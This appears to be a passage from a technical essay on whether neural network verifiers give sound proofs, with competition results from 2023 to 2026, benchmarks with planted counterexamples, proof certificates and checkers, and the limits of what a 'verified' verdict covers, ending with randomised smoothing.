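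Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported "verified" for every problem in this benchmark in 2023, and no other participant had a counterexample to any of them. Zhou and colleagues write that the results later proved unsound because of issues with an external solver, though their own analysis is more cautious about the cause. Marabou's developers suspect a bug in how it works with the quadratic programming part of Gurobi, but nobody has identified the specific fault.

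Zhou and colleagues then gave the 2023 version of Marabou two even smaller transformers with a total of 20 planted counterexamples. Marabou returned "verified" for 19 of these 20 false properties. It also "verified" all 20 ordinary problems for the same networks, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none of them within the time limit. The 2024 version of Marabou doesn't support transformers at all.

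The 2026 competition reused the transformer benchmark, and a similar pattern appeared. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, received credit for proving all 200 properties. α,β-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. No tool found a counterexample.

ACT's 200 "verified" verdicts may well all be correct. The designers had removed the images on which a strong attack could succeed, so most of the remaining properties are probably true. But for the same reason, the benchmark can't distinguish ACT from a program that always prints "verified", which would also have scored the full 2,000 points. The designers acknowledge this weakness and refer readers to Zhou and colleagues for soundness tests that include transformers.

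ACT's other results give some reason for caution. On CIFAR-100 it proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127, so ACT isn't generally the stronger prover. On a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, ACT received credit for all 64 true properties but only one of the eight false ones. It lost points on the other seven, so it either called them verified or gave counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. Neither result shows that any of ACT's transformer proofs are wrong. Running ACT on transformers with planted counterexamples, as Zhou and colleagues did with Marabou, would be a more direct test.

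The uncertainty also affects the other tools' scores. The organisers scale each benchmark to its best result, so α,β-CROWN received 61.5 points for its 123 proofs, when it would have received 100 without ACT.

### Which counterexamples count

A counterexample can refute a proof only if the organisers accept it, which sometimes depends on small numerical differences. The tolerance they allowed before 2026 could make a valid proof look wrong. Suppose a network outputs its input x, the region is all x from 0 to 1, and the property is that the output stays below 1.0000005. The property is true, but if the organisers allow inputs to leave the region by up to 0.000001, they will accept x = 1.0000008 as a counterexample.

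Ladner and colleagues give this as the reason for the stricter 2026 rule, which no longer accepts inputs outside the region. Running every counterexample on the same version of ONNX Runtime makes the decision repeatable, but ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a different program or processor might still produce the opposite result for an input extremely close to the boundary.

The number of incorrect results in a competition therefore depends partly on its rules. A looser rule for accepting counterexamples makes more proofs appear wrong, while a stricter rule rejects more counterexamples, so the tools that submitted them lose points. Scoring choices can also change the ranking. Kaulen and colleagues considered an alternative scoring scheme for the 2025 competition, under which NNV and nnenum would have swapped fifth and sixth place.

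### Sorting the penalties of 2026

The 2026 report counts wrong answers and missing counterexamples together. The individual benchmark results show where each tool lost points.

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
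| SuperSimple | 14 | All on networks built from logical formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Both on image generators |
| CORA | 1 | A network built from a logical formula |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Many of these penalties were not caused by wrong proofs. Agate's results fit its developer's account of a bug in the code that wrote the counterexamples. Agate received no credit for any counterexample in the competition. On ACAS Xu, it lost points on 46 of the 47 false properties and on none of the true ones, as would be expected if it had found real violations but written the counterexample files incorrectly.

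ACT received three penalties on ACAS Xu, all for properties that other tools proved. "Verified" would have been the right answer for each, so ACT must have been penalized for claiming violations that don't exist, not for wrong proofs.

A penalty on a false property is harder to interpret, because the tool may have wrongly reported the property as verified or submitted an invalid counterexample. SobolBox answered all 21 problems about image generators, and the winner refuted 12 of them. SobolBox received credit for refuting 10, so its two penalties must be for the other two false properties. It probably reported both as verified, since it bases its "unsat" answers on sampling, but the totals don't rule out an invalid counterexample. CORA's one penalty is also on a false property, and the totals don't show which mistake it made.

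At least 58 of NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on the sentence classifiers were on false properties. The winner and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 of these problems and found 418 true properties. NeuralSAT proved 390 of those, so at most 28 of its penalties could have been on true properties.

The new ban on inputs slightly outside the region may explain many of NeuralSAT's penalties. The competition reports list the same version of its code for 2025 and 2026, so its developers may not have adapted it to the ban. When a tool places a counterexample on the edge of the region, rounding the numbers it writes to the file can push the counterexample outside. Such a counterexample could have passed under the old tolerance.

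The totals therefore don't prove that any tool produced a wrong proof, although they are consistent with dozens of wrong proofs. The organisers have published each tool's result files, which record whether the tool answered "sat" or "unsat" on each problem. Users could judge soundness much better if a report counted the two kinds of error separately instead of together.

### Networks with planted counterexamples

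SoundnessBench, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, contains 26 small networks with planted counterexamples, so no other tool has to find one. The networks have nine designs and take between 10 and 75 input values. For each network, the researchers generated 20 random inputs with random labels and chose a counterexample near each of 10 inputs. The other 10 have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

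Misclassifying the planted points conflicts with resisting attacks everywhere else, so the training minimises the sum of two losses, one for each aim. The first loss, for each planted counterexample, is

max(0, correct score − wrong score + 0.01).

If the correct class scores 2.000 and the wrong class 2.004, this loss is 0.006, and training continues to raise the wrong class's score. At 2.010 the loss reaches zero and training stops raising it. A larger lead would make the counterexample easier to find, because the scores at nearby inputs would shift more noticeably towards the wrong class.

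The second loss comes from adversarial training. In each round, an attack searches for input changes that cause errors, and training corrects the network's answers on the changed inputs. At first this didn't work, because correcting the newest errors tended to bring back old ones. Zhou and colleagues solved this with a *sliding window*, training the network on the attack results of the last 300 rounds together.

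They tested both techniques on four networks of one simple design, with five training runs each. On average, at most 1.2 of 10 counterexamples stayed hidden without the capped loss, compared with between 5.8 and 10 with it. With a window of one or ten rounds, none stayed hidden.

The stronger attacks run after training used 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, plus AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. They found 54 of the 260 planted counterexamples and missed the other 206. The missed counterexamples lie close to the corners of the permitted box, and the misclassified regions around them are tiny. In one network with ε = 0.5, the nearest correctly classified point was on average 0.00026 away.

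### The bugs that SoundnessBench exposed

Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou. The 2023 version of Marabou made errors on transformers and also wrongly verified all ten planted cases for a network with the smooth activation function tanh. The researchers also found a bug that affected α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

That bug concerned average pooling, in which a layer slides a small window across its input and replaces the values in each window with their mean. The *stride* is the distance the window moves each time. Both tools calculate their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which was written for strides equal to the window's width. For networks with any other stride, it gave wrong bounds without warning. One such network had nine planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN reported "verified" for all nine or for six, depending on how it split the problem,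 and NeuralSAT for nine or three. The library's developers have since used these test cases to fix the bug.

In this example, two verifiers from different universities agreed on false proofs because they shared a library, auto_LiRPA, which SuperSimple also uses. Agreement between tools is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct when the tools share code.

A tool can also pass the test by proving very little. PyRAT made no errors on the networks with average pooling, but it didn't prove any of the ordinary problems for them either, so its result there is almost no evidence about whether its bounds for average pooling are correct.

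Zhou and colleagues deliberately added errors to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large an error must be before SoundnessBench reveals it. In one experiment, they made the tools shrink the input region and the bounds inside the network, and the first wrong proof appeared when the reduction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network. In another, they made the tools randomly discard some of the parts created by branch and bound, and the first wrong proof appeared when the tools discarded 38% to 45% of them.

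These thresholds are high. A verifier that skipped one part in ten would be badly broken, yet it could have passed this test on the networks used. Each split creates two parts, so a tool that discards 40% of them still keeps an average of 1.2 per split. Unless it can prove enough of those, its list keeps growing until it runs out of time and returns "unknown", so a timeout on problems this difficult can hide a serious bug. The much smaller errors from rounding would be even harder to detect.

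### Results on the 60 problems of 2026

The 2026 competition included 60 SoundnessBench problems on two networks. The table's last column is calculated from the others and includes timeouts and crashes as well as explicit "unknown" answers.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Penalties | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
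| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |

CORA found no counterexamples, but it also didn't report a proof for any of the 45 properties that α,β-CROWN refuted. "Unknown" was the correct answer for a sound tool that had found no counterexample. The same goes for PyRAT and SuperSimple.

The results for α,β-CROWN also show that planted counterexamples don't stay hidden forever, although it missed most of them in the original experiments. A verifier that finds a counterexample by searching no longer reaches the part of its program that the benchmark is meant to test. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend retraining the networks against new attacks as they appear.

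### Problems with known answers

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark from logical formulas whose answers he knew in advance, so no attack or second verifier has to confirm them. He generated 50 formulas that can be made true by some assignment of true and false to their variables and 50 that cannot, with 2 to 100 variables each. He then turned each formula into a network with one hidden layer.

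α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright settled all 100 problems correctly in 2026. ACT refuted all 50 false properties but proved only one of the 50 true ones. SuperSimple proved 31, refuted 34 and lost points on 14.

The correct answers are known for these networks, so any wrong proof would be caught. But the networks are very simple, with no average pooling or transformer layers, so a verifier could get a perfect score and still have either of the bugs that Zhou and colleagues found. SoundnessBench covers more kinds of layer, but its answers are certain only for the planted cases.

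### Checking the bounds instead of the verdict

A developer can also look for mistakes in the intermediate results. ACT includes a check that runs the network on sample inputs and compares the values that occur with the bounds ACT has calculated. If a value falls outside its bounds, the bounds are wrong, even if the final verdict is correct.

In the earlier network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1, the second node can reach 0.5. Suppose a bug makes the verifier limit it to 0.3. The upper bound on f uses only the node's smallest value, 0, so the verifier would still correctly prove f ≤ 1, and no counterexample could expose the bug. But running the network at x = 0.9 gives the node a value of 0.4, which exceeds the verifier's limit and reveals the error.

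Comparing sampled values with the computed bounds works on any network that the tool can run, even when the property is true. The result depends on which inputs the developer samples. If only inputs in a small corner of the region violate a bound, the samples may miss them. Loose bounds can also hide errors because few real values come near their edges. The comparison won't reveal that branch and bound has skipped part of the region, so the developer has to check separately that the parts cover all of it.

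In ConstraintFlow, the language for writing verifiers, a developer writes the bounding rule for each kind of layer, and an automatic procedure tries to prove that the resulting bounds always contain the true value for any network up to a chosen size. For an unstable ReLU, the correct upper line is λ(z − l). If a developer forgot the lower bound l and wrote λz, the procedure could refute the rule with l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, where the line gives 0.5 but the ReLU outputs 1.

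Such a proof covers all inputs, which sampling can't do. But it applies to the rule as written, and a program can still use a correct rule where it doesn't hold. For example, a rule for windows that don't overlap may be valid, but auto_LiRPA wrongly assumed that every average pooling layer has such windows.

### Vibecheck, a verifier written with an AI coding system

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University first entered Vibecheck in the 2026 competition. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they created it mainly by instructing an AI system. They built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It came second with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0 and settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It has no recorded incorrect result in either track.

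The organisers ran Vibecheck's counterexamples for the 1,161 properties it refuted, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the code that found them. For most of its 1,947 proofs, however, the organisers know only that nobody has found a counterexample.

Some further evidence supports Vibecheck's proofs. It proved all 50 true properties in SAT ReLU, where the answers are known, and on SoundnessBench it left at least six false properties undecided rather than claiming to have proved them. It did not claim more proofs than α,β-CROWN in any of the 24 main-track benchmarks, so it has nothing like ACT's 77 extra proofs. However, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN share some methods, and both can use the Gurobi solver, so they may also share some errors. Some of the benchmarks have also been public for years, so a developer or a coding system could have corrected Vibecheck until it matched the published answers.

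Vibecheck's clean record is strong evidence against wrong proofs only if the competition was likely to catch them. If Vibecheck had produced five wrong proofs, and each had an independent 50% chance of being caught, the probability that all five went unnoticed would be about 3%. If each had a 10% chance of being caught, that probability would be 59%. The actual chance of catching a wrong proof is unknown and is probably lowest on problems that few tools can solve.

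Vibecheck finished without a recorded error, as did PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v. Vibecheck's record covers only one version of the program, run with particular settings on particular networks. α,β-CROWN also had years of good competition results before a network with overlapping pooling windows revealed the error in its library.

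## Proofs that a second program can check

Anyone can test the counterexample that comes with a "falsified" verdict, but a "verified" verdict normally comes with nothing to check. Some verifiers therefore write a *certificate*, a record of the proof that a second program, the *proof checker*, can confirm step by step.

If a mistake in the verifier spoils a proof, the checker should reject the certificate. Users therefore need to trust only the checker, which can be small and slow while the verifier stays large and fast. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines of code, while one checker for their proofs has about 800. Certificates also mean that only the checker needs verifying, which matters because verifying the verifier is usually infeasible, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out.

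### What a certificate contains

For a verifier that uses branch and bound, the certificate is a tree. Each fork records a case split, and each leaf records why its case contains no violation. The checker confirms that the splits cover every case and that the reasoning at every leaf is valid.

Proving that the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) satisfies f ≤ 0.6 takes only one split. If a and b are the outputs of the two ReLUs, a violation means a − 2b > 0.6.

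- **If x ≤ 0**, then a is 0 and a violation requires −2b > 0.6. But b ≥ 0, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Multiplying b ≥ 0 by 2 and adding it to the first inequality gives 0 > 0.6, which is impossible.
- **If x ≥ 0**, then a equals x and a violation requires x − 2b > 0.6. The second ReLU guarantees b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5. Adding all three inequalities gives x > x + 0.1, which is also impossible.

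The whole certificate consists of the split and two lists of weights, (1, 2) and (1, 1, 1). A verifier might try many splits and bounds before it finds this proof, but the checker only has to multiply and add a few numbers.

*Farkas' lemma* guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them, with no negative weights, cancels every variable and leaves a false statement about numbers. An infeasible leaf with only linear constraints therefore has a short proof that it has no solution, with one weight per constraint. A linear programming solver can produce the weights while it solves the problem.

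In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues used a version of the lemma in the verifier Marabou. Their certificates store one weight per equation, and the checker fills in the bounds on the variables. In one of their examples, the weighted equations add up to −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0, with x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and b₂ ≥ 0. The left side can't exceed −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it can't be 0.

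Some steps can't be justified by a weighted sum of the equations alone. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, the shape of the ReLU implies that its input is also at most 5. The certificate records such a step as a *lemma* and names the rule that justifies it, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

A certificate can still be enormous, because the tree may have exponentially many leaves. If every true property had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, meaning that "no" answers to NP questions would always have short proofs, as "yes" answers do. Whether NP equals coNP is a major open problem.

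### Certificates from Marabou

Isac, Barrett and colleagues tested their method on 180 ACAS Xu problems, of which Marabou verified 113. The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, and the checker rejected the reasons given at 77 of them, about one in 19,000. The checker fully confirmed 97 of the 113 certificates.

A checker can reject a certificate even when the property is true. When the researchers gave the 77 failed leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, it proved each case impossible in under 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts on these cases were right, but rounding had probably introduced errors into its proofs. The researchers suggest combining the two kinds of tool in general, with a fast verifier for most cases and a precise solver for the few whose proofs fail the check.

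Writing the certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them took less time than the original verification. The full overhead is probably higher, because Isac and colleagues turned off several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds that the proof mechanism didn't yet support. The mechanism also didn't cover preprocessing, the simplification Marabou does before the search begins, so an error there could produce a valid certificate for the wrong problem.

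*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) gives two reasons why certificates slow verification down. The verifier has to disable optimisations, and it needs memory to store the proof as it grows. The paper proposes more compact proofs based on a simplified version of the network, but describes this as work in progress.

Much of a certificate may be unnecessary. Marabou records lemmas as it finds them, before it is clear whether the final contradiction will depend on them. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace back from each contradiction to the lemmas it depends on and delete the rest. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification itself took 7% to 20% longer.

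### Who checks the checker

Marabou's first checker was an ordinary program, so it could have had bugs. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a version written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover that developers can use to prove parts of their program correct. Users can choose slower data structures that have been proven correct, or let the checker accept some parts of the certificate without checking them, which saves time but provides less assurance.

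A later verifier, *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), uses an existing checker instead. It combines Marabou with a SAT solver, a program that searches over true-or-false choices, here the sign of each ReLU. Picid writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that several independent checkers can read. The researchers used Carcara, which nobody has formally verified but which avoids rounding by using numbers of any length. They knew of only one formally verified checker for neural network proofs, and it was limited to small networks because it lacked support for basic optimisations.

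More than 99.9% of Picid's proofs passed. Picid also returned one wrong verdict, and the proof mechanism narrowed down the steps where the error could have arisen. When Marabou can't confirm its reason for a step, Picid marks the step in the file as a *hole*, meaning it is unproven. A reader can see which part of the argument is missing, which a "verified" verdict alone would not show.

Certificates can also speed up the search. Suppose Picid has fixed the signs of ten ReLUs when it reaches a contradiction, but the proof uses only two of them. Every other case with those two signs is impossible for the same reason, so Picid can skip them. Picid was much faster than the existing tools that produce comparable proofs. Checking the proofs was still demanding, and the researchers allowed it 64 GB of memory, twice as much as for verification.

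### Certificates without reasons at the leaves

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) presents a proof format that different verifiers can share. Many verifiers split on the signs of ReLU inputs but use different methods to rule out each case, so the format records only the tree of splits, without the reasoning for each case. For the small network above, the file would list the cases x < 0 and x ≥ 0 as impossible. For each leaf of the tree, the paper's checker, APTPchecker, builds a mixed-integer program from the original network and uses the Gurobi solver to confirm that the program has no solution.

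They adapted α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to write such files and ran tests on 400 true properties of 16 ReLU networks with up to 3,920 neurons each. A problem counted as solved if verification, writing the proof and checking it all finished within 1,000 seconds.

| Networks | Problems | NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | Marabou with its own checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 200 | 186 | 69 |
| Convolutional | 200 | 177 | 1 |
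| Total | 400 | 363 | 70 |

These totals also reflect the speed of the two verifiers. To compare the checkers alone, Duong and colleagues used 54 problems that Marabou had verified. APTPchecker's slowest check took 38 seconds, and the slowest by Marabou's checker took 785 seconds.

Because the file contains no reasons, the checker has to solve each leaf again, and how long that takes depends on where the verifier stopped splitting. A proof with few leaves can still be slow to check if many ReLUs are left undecided. NeuralSAT's proofs had a median of 36 leaves, against 180 for α,β-CROWN, but its problems typically had 545 undecided ReLUs, against 179 for α,β-CROWN's.

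This approach also requires more trust than one based on Farkas weights. Anyone can check a weighted sum with exact arithmetic, but APTPchecker relies on Gurobi, so a network like the one Zombori and colleagues built might cause errors in both the verifier and the checker. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* suggests using several solvers to guard against this. However, APTPchecker doesn't rely on the verifier's bounds, so in principle it could catch a bug like the one in auto_LiRPA, provided its own bounds don't come from the same library.

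The developers also used an automatic tool to analyse a simplified version of APTPchecker's code, assuming that Gurobi is correct. The tool confirmed the expected result on 58 paths through the program and then reached its time limit, so its overall verdict on the checker was "unknown".

### Certificates for linear bounds

The leading verifiers settle most cases with fast linear bounds such as CROWN's, which they usually compute on a graphics processor. A certificate for such a bound could list the slopes the verifier chose, and the checker would recompute the bound from them without repeating the search. For the small network and the property f ≤ 0.8, the certificate would be a single number, α = 0.25.

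*TorchLean* (2026) takes a step in this direction with Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof. An outside verifier supplies a bound or certificate, and Lean checks it against the network as defined in Lean. If the checker recomputes an upper bound of 0.75, a certificate with a bound of 0.8 passes, because a looser bound is still valid. A certificate with a bound of 0.7 fails unless the checker can prove that tighter bound separately. TorchLean can also calculate bounds itself, but only for small demonstration networks.

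Rounding makes such certificates harder to check. α,β-CROWN calculates in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, and a checker that rounds outwards will get a slightly weaker bound. If the original bound passed by only a tiny margin, the checker's bound may fail. A verifier could allow for this by continuing until each bound passes by a slightly larger margin, but that would take more splits.

### Proving the certifier correct

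Developers can also prove that the program issuing the verdicts is correct, so that individual verdicts need no certificate. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) does this for fully connected ReLU networks. The developers wrote the certifier in Dafny, a language whose tools check a program against a precise statement of what it should do. The certifier calculates Lipschitz bounds once per network, then uses them to check each output.

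This works because a Lipschitz certifier is simple. It needs no case splits, and each check after the first stage takes very little computation. A branch-and-bound verifier has far more code, and its developers would have to update the proof whenever they changed the program. But Lipschitz bounds can be too loose to certify much on a network that wasn't trained for them, and the Dafny certifier follows a method for training networks that suit these bounds. An unproven verifier can handle more networks, but somebody has to check its certificates.

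A proof about a certifier may still assume that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Because of this assumption, the machine-checked certifier in Murray's tests certified images that had counterexamples.

### What a checked proof still assumes

A system's *trusted base* is the parts that must be correct for its conclusion to hold. A certificate removes most of the verifier from this base, but the following parts remain:

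The checker has to read the network and property as the user intended. Until 2026, the competition's file format had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own. Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what the tools accepted. The new version of the format comes with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. A shared parser removes these differences, but a bug in it would affect the verifier and the checker in the same way.

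Picid can't handle a property that lists several alternatives, so for digit classifiers the researchers split each robustness property into nine queries, one for each wrong digit. Nine valid proofs establish robustness only if the queries together cover the original property. If a script left one out, the other eight proofs would still pass. An engineer translating a property by hand can make a similar mistake, such as forgetting that the lowest score wins in ACAS Xu.

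**Choosing the property.** The checker has no information about whether the region covers the situations that matter, or whether the required behaviour is safe.

**Running the network.** All the certificates described here concern a network in exact arithmetic, so they support theoretical soundness but not deployed soundness.

Users must also still trust the checker, its compiler and the computer it runs on. Independent checkers reduce the dependence on any one of them, and a standard proof format such as Alethe makes it easier to use several.

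### Certificates for unfinished runs

An "unknown" verdict normally comes with no certificate because at least one case is still open, but the closed cases could still have certificates. If a verifier stops after proving the case x ≤ 0 for the small network, the weights (1, 2) remain a valid proof that no input in that half violates f ≤ 0.6. To check such partial proofs, a checker would have to accept a tree with missing branches and report which cases it had confirmed. APTPchecker requires every split to have both branches and rejects any other tree as invalid.

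### Why competitions don't require proofs yet

The 2026 competition didn't require evidence for a "verified" verdict, whereas SV-COMP does in many categories. Ladner and colleagues treat requiring proofs as a longer-term goal.

One obstacle to requiring certificates is the variety of networks in the neural network competition. Picid supports only ReLU networks, and APTPchecker doesn't yet support residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. Neither supports vision transformers, the networks on which Marabou gave its wrong verdicts in 2023. If certificates were compulsory today, the organisers would have to drop or exempt some of the benchmarks where wrong proofs are hardest to detect.

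Requiring proofs would also favour tools whose methods are easy to record. Zhou and colleagues note that proof-producing verifiers depend on one particular base verifier and can't test most others. The shared format reduces this problem for tools that split on ReLUs, but it doesn't record splits on the input region, which work well for networks with few inputs. Duong and colleagues left ACAS Xu out of their tests because verifiers could solve its problems without splitting on ReLUs.

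The organisers would also need more computing time to check proofs, and a rule for scoring correct verdicts whose proofs fail the check or take too long. In the tests by Duong and colleagues, APTPchecker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of proofs, depending on the verifier and its settings. If unconfirmed proofs scored zero, a tool could lose credit for up to 6.3% of its proofs in such a test, even if every verdict was correct.

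## What a "verified" verdict guarantees

Checking a certificate can confirm that a proof is valid, but a reader still has to know what the proof covers. In the 2026 competition, "unsat" stood for several guarantees, judging by the developers' descriptions, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

| Tool | How it reaches "unsat" | What its developers claim |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | Zonotope bounds and splitting | Valid despite the tool's own rounding, when it runs on a CPU |
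| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds and splitting, in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic | A proof, with no claim about rounding |
| NNV, conformal option | Statistics on sampled inputs | A probabilistic guarantee only |
| SobolBox | A search for the most extreme outputs | High confidence, but unsound |

Knowing which tool produced a verdict isn't enough to tell which guarantee applies. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claimed soundness under floating-point arithmetic unconditionally, and they ran the tool on a machine without a GPU. In 2026 they added the words "on CPU" to the claim and chose a machine with a GPU. A PyRAT verdict from 2026 therefore carries the stronger guarantee only if the CPU computed the bounds. The α,β-CROWN team lists both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic but doesn't say which it used on each benchmark. NNV's 1,028 "unsat" verdicts in the main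 track are all counted together, so the total doesn't show whether any came from its conformal option. The newer tool n2v, from the same university, offers a similar option.

### How far a search can go

SobolBox first spreads sample points evenly over the region using a Sobol sequence, a standard method for this. If none of them violates the property, it takes the points with the most extreme outputs and tries to push those outputs further, first with a swarm of points that move through the region together and then with small local steps. It also searches around the resulting points for violations. Finally, it checks whether the range of outputs it has found contains a violation.

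That range can only be too narrow, unlike a relaxation's range, which can only be too wide. The earlier network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) has a maximum of 0.5. If a search stops at an output of 0.49, a tool of this kind will report the false property f ≤ 0.495 as verified.

SobolBox finished last of seven tools in 2025 and 12th of 13 in 2026, with 450.8 points. It did much better on four benchmarks with very few inputs.

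| Benchmark | Inputs | Credited "unsat" | Credited "sat" | Penalties | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 | 100.0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 100.0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 115 | 42 | 0 | 84.4 |
| Image generators | 5 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

On the first two benchmarks, SobolBox scored as many points as α,β-CROWN. Its answers there were probably all correct, because eight other tools solved every taxiing problem and four others solved every lattice problem. The evidence is weaker for the image generators. α,β-CROWN, the winner, proved only eight of those properties, so at least one of SobolBox's nine "unsat" verdicts earned points without a proof from α,β-CROWN.

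These four benchmarks account for 203 of SobolBox's 204 "unsat" verdicts. A search can cover a region with five inputs fairly well, since ten values per input give only 100,000 combinations, but with 30 inputs the same spacing would need 10³⁰ points. On the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs, SobolBox found 203 counterexamples and received no credit for any "unsat".

"High confidence" has no number attached here. The usual statistical formulas assume random, independent samples, and a Sobol sequence places its points on purpose.

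### What the proof is about

The strength of a guarantee depends on the arithmetic it covers, whether it is certain or probabilistic, the input region, the property, and whether it concerns the network alone or the system around it. Szász and colleagues showed that a property proved for exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network. Even when the proofs are certain, the competition's benchmarks vary widely in region, property, and whether they concern the network alone or the surrounding system.

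A "verified" verdict covers only the input region that was checked. In an image benchmark such as CIFAR-100, each region is a small box around one test image, and a proof for that box gives no guarantee about a new photograph outside it. A developer can estimate statistically how often new photographs would pass. Konstantin Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 classifier had a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 test images. If future images come from the same source, sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way, at the 95% confidence level.

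Cersyve, a benchmark of networks meant to certify that a controlled system stays safe, is at the other extreme. Its properties must hold everywhere in a bounded state space, so a proof covers even the states within those bounds that no test visited. The systems have only two to six state variables, which helps explain why three tools could settle all 12 problems.

Some regions are hard to describe in everyday terms. Each region in the sentence benchmark was built by rewording a sentence in many ways, turning every version into a list of 30 numbers, and taking the smallest box that contains all the lists. A "verified" verdict covers every point in that box. However, some of those points may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that wasn't generated may lie outside the box.

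The taxiing benchmark has a similar limitation. Its controller steers an aircraft using camera images, but in the benchmark a second network generates those images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The proofs therefore cover only images that this generator can produce, and a real camera might record others.

A "verified" verdict covers only the property that was checked. In the competition's YOLO benchmark, the network detects objects in an image and draws a box around each. It proposes five boxes in each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, or 845 in all. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence after the image changes slightly. The other 844 boxes could be wrong, and the network could report a pedestrian who isn't there, without violating the property. A reader told only that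 the object detector was "verified as robust" would probably expect a stronger guarantee.

The ACAS Xu properties concern the advice the network gives at one moment. Proving them doesn't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. CORA can analyse a network together with the system it controls, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance for a certain time, but the proof then also relies on a model of that system.

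The task in the LSNC-ReLU benchmark is to prove that a controller stabilises a small four-rotor drone. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that verifiers would have to handle only ReLUs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the rest. All 68 proofs hold for the approximating network. To transfer them to a real drone, an engineer would also have to bound the difference between that network and the drone's actual motion.

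### Randomised smoothing

Verifiers that analyse a network's internal structure scale poorly to very large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box and building a new classifier from it. The new classifier runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the class that the network chooses most often. The noise is Gaussian, and its standard deviation σ sets its strength.

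Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an image can change before the new classifier's answer can change. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common class. If p is above one half, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Its value is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for p = 0.9, and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

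R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Earlier examples limited each pixel separately. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 1/255, the altered image can be at most √3,072/255, or about 0.22, from the original, so any larger radius covers all of these changes.

The proof of the formula looks for the worst network that still fits the evidence. Suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance d. The move does the most damage if the network's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to it. For such a network, the probability of the original class falls from p to

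Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ converts positions on the bell curve back into probabilities. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). No larger radius is possible from p alone, because this worst-case network is consistent with p and changes its answer just beyond R.

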